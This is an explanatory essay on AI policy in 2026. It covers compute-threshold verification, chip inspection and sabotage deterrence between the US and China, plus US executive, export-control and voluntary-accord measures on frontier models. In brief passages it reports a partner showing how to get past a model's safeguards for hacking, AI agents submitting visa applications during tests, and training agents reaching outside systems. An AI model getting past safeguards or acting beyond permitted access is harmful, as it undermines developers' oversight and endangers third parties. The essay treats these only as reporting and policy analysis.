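A promise to keep AI under human control doesn't specify what an inspector should check. A CNN analysis relayed in Newsbomb's *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία* compares the summits with the nuclear talks of the 1980s and suggests that an equivalent deal today might limit AI development or open each country's AI industry to the other. For such a limit to work, the two governments would have to agree on what to count, how to inspect it and how to respond to cheating.

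Advanced chips and the training runs that use them are the easiest things to count. Suppose a treaty banned runs of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but a large training run might use only 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run at that limit would therefore need 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million days on one chip. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

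| Number of chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | Over 10 years | About 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 | 289 days | About 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | About 140 megawatts |

A small group of chips is easy to hide but too slow to matter. A very large one finishes in a month, but it needs as much electricity as a small city and would be hard to conceal from satellites and power companies. The difficult case is a medium-sized group, because a government might hide 10,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building and finish within a year. Newer chips make hiding them easier, because fewer are needed for the same work.

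Inspectors would then need to know what the chips in declared data centres are doing. If they visited every 90 days, they would see a 289-day run at least three times, but a 29-day run would have only about a one in three chance of overlapping with a visit. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare these snapshots with the developer's account of the run, even if they had not visited during it. Companies and armed forces would still worry that inspectors might steal secrets.

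The limit would also need regular changes. If better methods halved each year the computing power needed for a given ability, a developer could reach that ability after two years with a quarter of the operations. Inspectors would therefore also have to test finished models.

NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, has called for parts of this system. He wants governments to monitor large-scale computing, license the biggest training runs and give independent auditors access to frontier systems. Some parts already exist in Europe and the United States. Laws in both use thresholds of computing power, the EU's AI Office can examine models, and American export rules create records of where some chips go. But neither the United States nor China lets the other inspect its data centres, and they have no shared count of chips.

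The two governments also haven't agreed on what to do about cheating. The obvious penalty for China would be losing access to American chips, but the United States already withholds the best ones, which weakens the threat. It could reward China for complying by selling it more chips, but China would then have more computing power if it later broke the agreement. China could threaten to stop exporting rare earths if the United States cheated. Cutting off either export would also hurt the country that did it, so each government would have to convince the other that it was willing to accept that harm.

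### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival take control of the world with AI if it could stop the project first. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They regard superintelligence as the "most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb", as quoted in The Week's *Could artificial superintelligence spell the end of humanity?*

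A worried state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then launch cyberattacks, first secretly to damage a training run and then openly, and finally bomb a data centre or its power supply. Because each government would expect this, neither would try for superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this deterrence already exists, since data centres are vulnerable, and they want to make it more stable. They suggest that governments build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

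Whether a government would carry out such a threat depends on how likely the rival is to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 100 if its rival gained lasting dominance. Sabotage would work half the time but carry a 2% risk of a war in which the state would lose 200, an expected loss of 4. If the rival's project has a chance p of bringing dominance, the expected benefit of sabotage is 100 × 0.5 × p, or 50p, so the state should sabotage the project only if p is above 8%. If the rival protects its data centres so well that sabotage works only a fifth of the time, the benefit falls to 20p, and the state should wait until p is above 20%.

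Critics doubt that governments could judge p well enough. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that recursive self-improvement makes a poor red line because outsiders may not recognise it in time. A project can look like ordinary commercial research until very late, and the same data centre might be training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A government that reacted early would attack many harmless projects, but waiting for proof might leave it too late to act. Supporters can reply that a vague threat still discourages a rival that doesn't know exactly where the line is, though vagueness also makes it more likely that one side crosses the line by accident.

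The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas sabotage would have to come first, which rewards whoever acts early. Copies of a model can survive the destruction of the building where it was trained. Cyber sabotage might delay a project by months and leave its developers more determined and secretive.

An attack on AI could also look like the start of a nuclear war. Actualno's account of the New York Times report describes a review of more than 100 Chinese studies, some of which warn that American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, while the United States has about 1,800 deployed and thousands more in storage. If Chinese leaders believed that an American system was about to make their arsenal useless, they would have a strong reason to sabotage it. If the United States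 struck Chinese data centres that also supported military command, Chinese leaders might fear that it would attack their missiles next.

Threats of sabotage would make inspections harder too. A government that gave inspectors a list of its data centres would also give its rival a list of targets, so it would have a reason to leave out the most important ones. Any agreement that relied on counting chips would probably have to include a promise not to attack the places where inspectors count them.

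## How the United States pursued both aims in 2026

A government can inspect its own companies without a treaty. The Trump administration had built its 2025 AI Action Plan around leadership in AI and had tried to override state safety laws. From June 2026 it also wanted to check frontier models for danger, but without passing a new law or slowing companies down. It started with voluntary testing, then used export law against one company, and in September persuaded six companies to sign a list of promises.

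### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Its first section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and then warns that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as part of the same policy as Trump's repeal of Biden's rules and his order against state AI laws.

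Section 2, on defending computers, gave officials 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury also had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If an AI model finds a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals use, the clearinghouse is supposed to confirm it, decide how urgent it is and help distribute the fix. Like the options from the Capitol roundtable, this would be useful whether or not AGI is close.

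Section 3 sets out how the government would see new models before their release:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models exceed it and so count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count.
3. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
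4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. If a company planned to give partners a model on 1 October and everyone else on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. In an earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, the request was for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) calculates that officials had until 1 August to design the scheme.

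The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that kept evading its developer's controls, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. Because the tests are classified, outside researchers can't check their quality. The section gives officials no power to stop a release if a model alarms them.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, so officials can't turn its testing scheme into a licence. This provision applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. An agency can therefore still require a licence if another law allows it.

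Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The section would be hard to apply to an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, because the main federal hacking law generally punishes people who gain access intentionally.

### The export order of 12 June

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most capable models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received the letter imposing this requirement at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic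 couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagree about why this was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too.

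According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Outsiders can't judge which account is right without seeing that evaluation.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It had also stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.

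Rozenshtein still found the government's authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's hacking advice might count as such information. A writer for the Harvard Law Review answered that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

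On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the order on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reports.

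### Speed without a standard

The best argument for using security law is that it is fast. Anthropic withdrew two models on the evening it received the letter, whereas the EU's AI Office began using its new powers by asking for documents. If a released model really did let criminals shut down power stations, a government would want to act within hours.

But Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no hearing before the order took effect, and the letter gave no details of the danger. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, did not have to approve the order. An author at the Cato Institute objected that other developers also offered models with advanced hacking skills, so the government should have treated them the same way. Leaving them out looked worse because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and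 Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the export order. The government may have had purely technical reasons, but a published standard would have made it easier to tell whether it was punishing a company it disliked.

The order also hurt American interests. Anthropic says it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Its customers had to use something else for 18 days, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes a competitive gap that widened each day. Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws. Foreign companies learned that Washington could cut off an American model overnight, which gives them a good reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve. That works against the administration's plan to make the world depend on American AI.

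Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. It controls foreigners' access, but an American criminal could use the same technique to get past Fable's safeguards. Like other limits on access, it does nothing about accidents inside a company.

The episode changed what "voluntary" meant in the June executive order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure. According to Mayer Brown, another developer released new models on 26 June to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. A company that fears a sudden ban may treat such a request as a requirement. It then faces something close to a licensing requirement, but without the written criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

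Anthropic did not object to the idea of such a power, and repeated in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Kessler expected more rules on releases but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### The White House accord

After the summer's incidents the administration turned to what companies do internally. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

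- Internal controls monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from getting into systems they should not reach.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls and the monitoring.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports from both and oversees the work.

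If an agent in training tries to contact an outside website without permission, the controls should block the connection and raise an alarm. If they don't, the internal team should find out why, the auditor should test whether the repair works, and the board committee should make sure that managers fund it. Each layer could catch a failure in the one before. But all four depend on people the company employs, hires or appoints, and the accord provides no means of enforcement if they do their jobs badly.

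Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing" and "morally binding". The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. President Biden also obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023.

Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", which the law firm Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. The administration's preferred alternative to regulation could therefore be challenged in court on the same grounds as a private agreement to slow development.

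### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Bessent are members, according to Carter. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

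Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to Trump. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third area goes beyond the June order, which left loss of control out of its tests. The February report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation.

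On 30 September, before his appointment, Clayton rejected a pause and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. He compared his aim to the way the United States had promoted "both aviation and safety at the same time", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison supports stricter rules than he was proposing, because an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a federal regulator has certified the design.

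Within three weeks Clayton was considering a legal duty to report incidents. The New York Times had reported that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton cited the case on 17 October as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reports, and said of companies whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards.

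The task force's leaders had already warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build the reporting system, and Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. The first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Until Congress passes a reporting law, companies that stay silent mainly risk the administration's displeasure and, after June, another export order.

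### The trade commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission can go further than the task force because it already has legal powers over companies. Ferguson has begun investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

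The inquiry might also give the accord some force. The commission has long treated companies' broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. It could apply the same reasoning if a signatory falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls. The commission would find it harder to punish a company that kept its promises poorly or withdrew from them openly.

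Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain regulations that create a "moat" against competitors. As chairman of the commission and vice chairman of the task force, he is investigating the companies while helping to decide what new duties they should have.

### The December undertakings

Officials met the six signatories again on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

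| Date | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates at least let outsiders check whether each company has hired an auditor by the new year. But auditors will start up to a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may have little to audit against at first. The board committees may have to review compliance with standards that are only days old. The December statement does not require the companies to publish the auditors' findings.

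### How the accord compares with a binding law

Illinois, whose frontier law also requires audits, offers the closest comparison.

| | Accord and December undertakings | Illinois law, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Six companies that chose to sign | Every developer above thresholds of computing power and revenue |
| Disclosure | Auditors and internal teams report to the board | Developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours |
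| Independence | Each company hires an "independent" auditor | The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Audits | Auditor hired by the end of 2026 | Required from 2028 |

The accord could produce auditors a year earlier, and it can change quickly if the first audits check the wrong things. Illinois does better on the other points, although its fines are small for companies of this size.

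It is hard to keep auditors independent under either arrangement, because the developer pays them. California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. The six companies could agree to use only auditors validated through that process.

The lack of a penalty matters most when a promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February because competitors were pressing ahead, and the accord would let it and the other five companies drop their audits for the same reason. A company that expected its rivals to leave the accord would also have less reason to spend heavily on controls.

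### Who gave way

The companies largely got their way on the pace of development. No company needs permission to train a model, and none has to slow down or hold back a finished model for longer than it chooses. The government cut its request for early access from 90 days to 30 before signing the June order, and it withdrew the export order after 18 days. Clayton said on 17 October that he wanted the government to be informed without "holding people back from making these developments", according to MeriTalk.

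The companies accepted more scrutiny during 2026. In January, no federal policy called for them to have an auditor, a board committee for AI safety or a month of government access. Six of them have now agreed to the auditor and the committee, and at least one has previewed new models to officials and released them gradually. Anthropic accepted conditions to get its models back, though it still considered the order a mistake.

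The administration has also decided that it needs to know more about AI's risks. At the start of the summer, it had a voluntary testing scheme that covered only hacking. By October it was studying loss of control and a legal duty to report incidents. The incidents probably influenced this change more than the arguments for safety laws, which the administration had heard for years. It still opposes broad legislation, so leadership remains its first priority, though with more safeguards than before. The June export order is the main exception, because for 18 days the administration put a security concern ahead of an American company's best products.

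Amodei wanted a law that would let the government block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Instead, audits were voluntary, and the government could still block models using an improvised power that lacked this protection.

### What the new Congress changes

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. When the new Congress meets in January, they will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get hearings and be able to subpoena documents. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. He would normally become chairman, and could then demand the evidence behind the June order.

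Congress also controls the budget. Kessler's bureau has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and in return legislators could insist on a published standard for restricting models.

Passing a law will be harder. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to end debate, so they will need some Republican support. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

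| Bill | What it would do | Progress in the present Congress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Set federal duties on risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation | In the House; its sponsors may drop the ban on stricter state laws |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Halt the largest training runs until federal reviews begin | In committee in both chambers |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to controlled technology | Passed the House in January 2026; pending in June |

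The FRONTIER Act is the most likely of the three to become a general safety law, because it has a sponsor from each party and overlaps with the accord the six companies have already signed. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. If the act passed, companies that had not signed the accord would have similar duties, and signatories could no longer escape theirs by withdrawing.

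The remote-access bill would remove one of the main legal doubts about the June order. It would not by itself add what the order lacked, such as a test that companies could apply in advance or a quick appeal. Democrats who dislike governing by private letter could make such additions a condition of their votes. The renaming order also directed officials to draft a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" by 28 November, and a change to the definition could alter which companies and products other federal AI laws cover.

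Mandatory incident reporting may be the easiest place to start. Clayton's task force is already considering it, and the state laws offer a model. If the February report recommends it, Trump would find it harder to veto a bill his own officials had asked for. The main disputes would then be over which incidents count and whether the public can see the reports.
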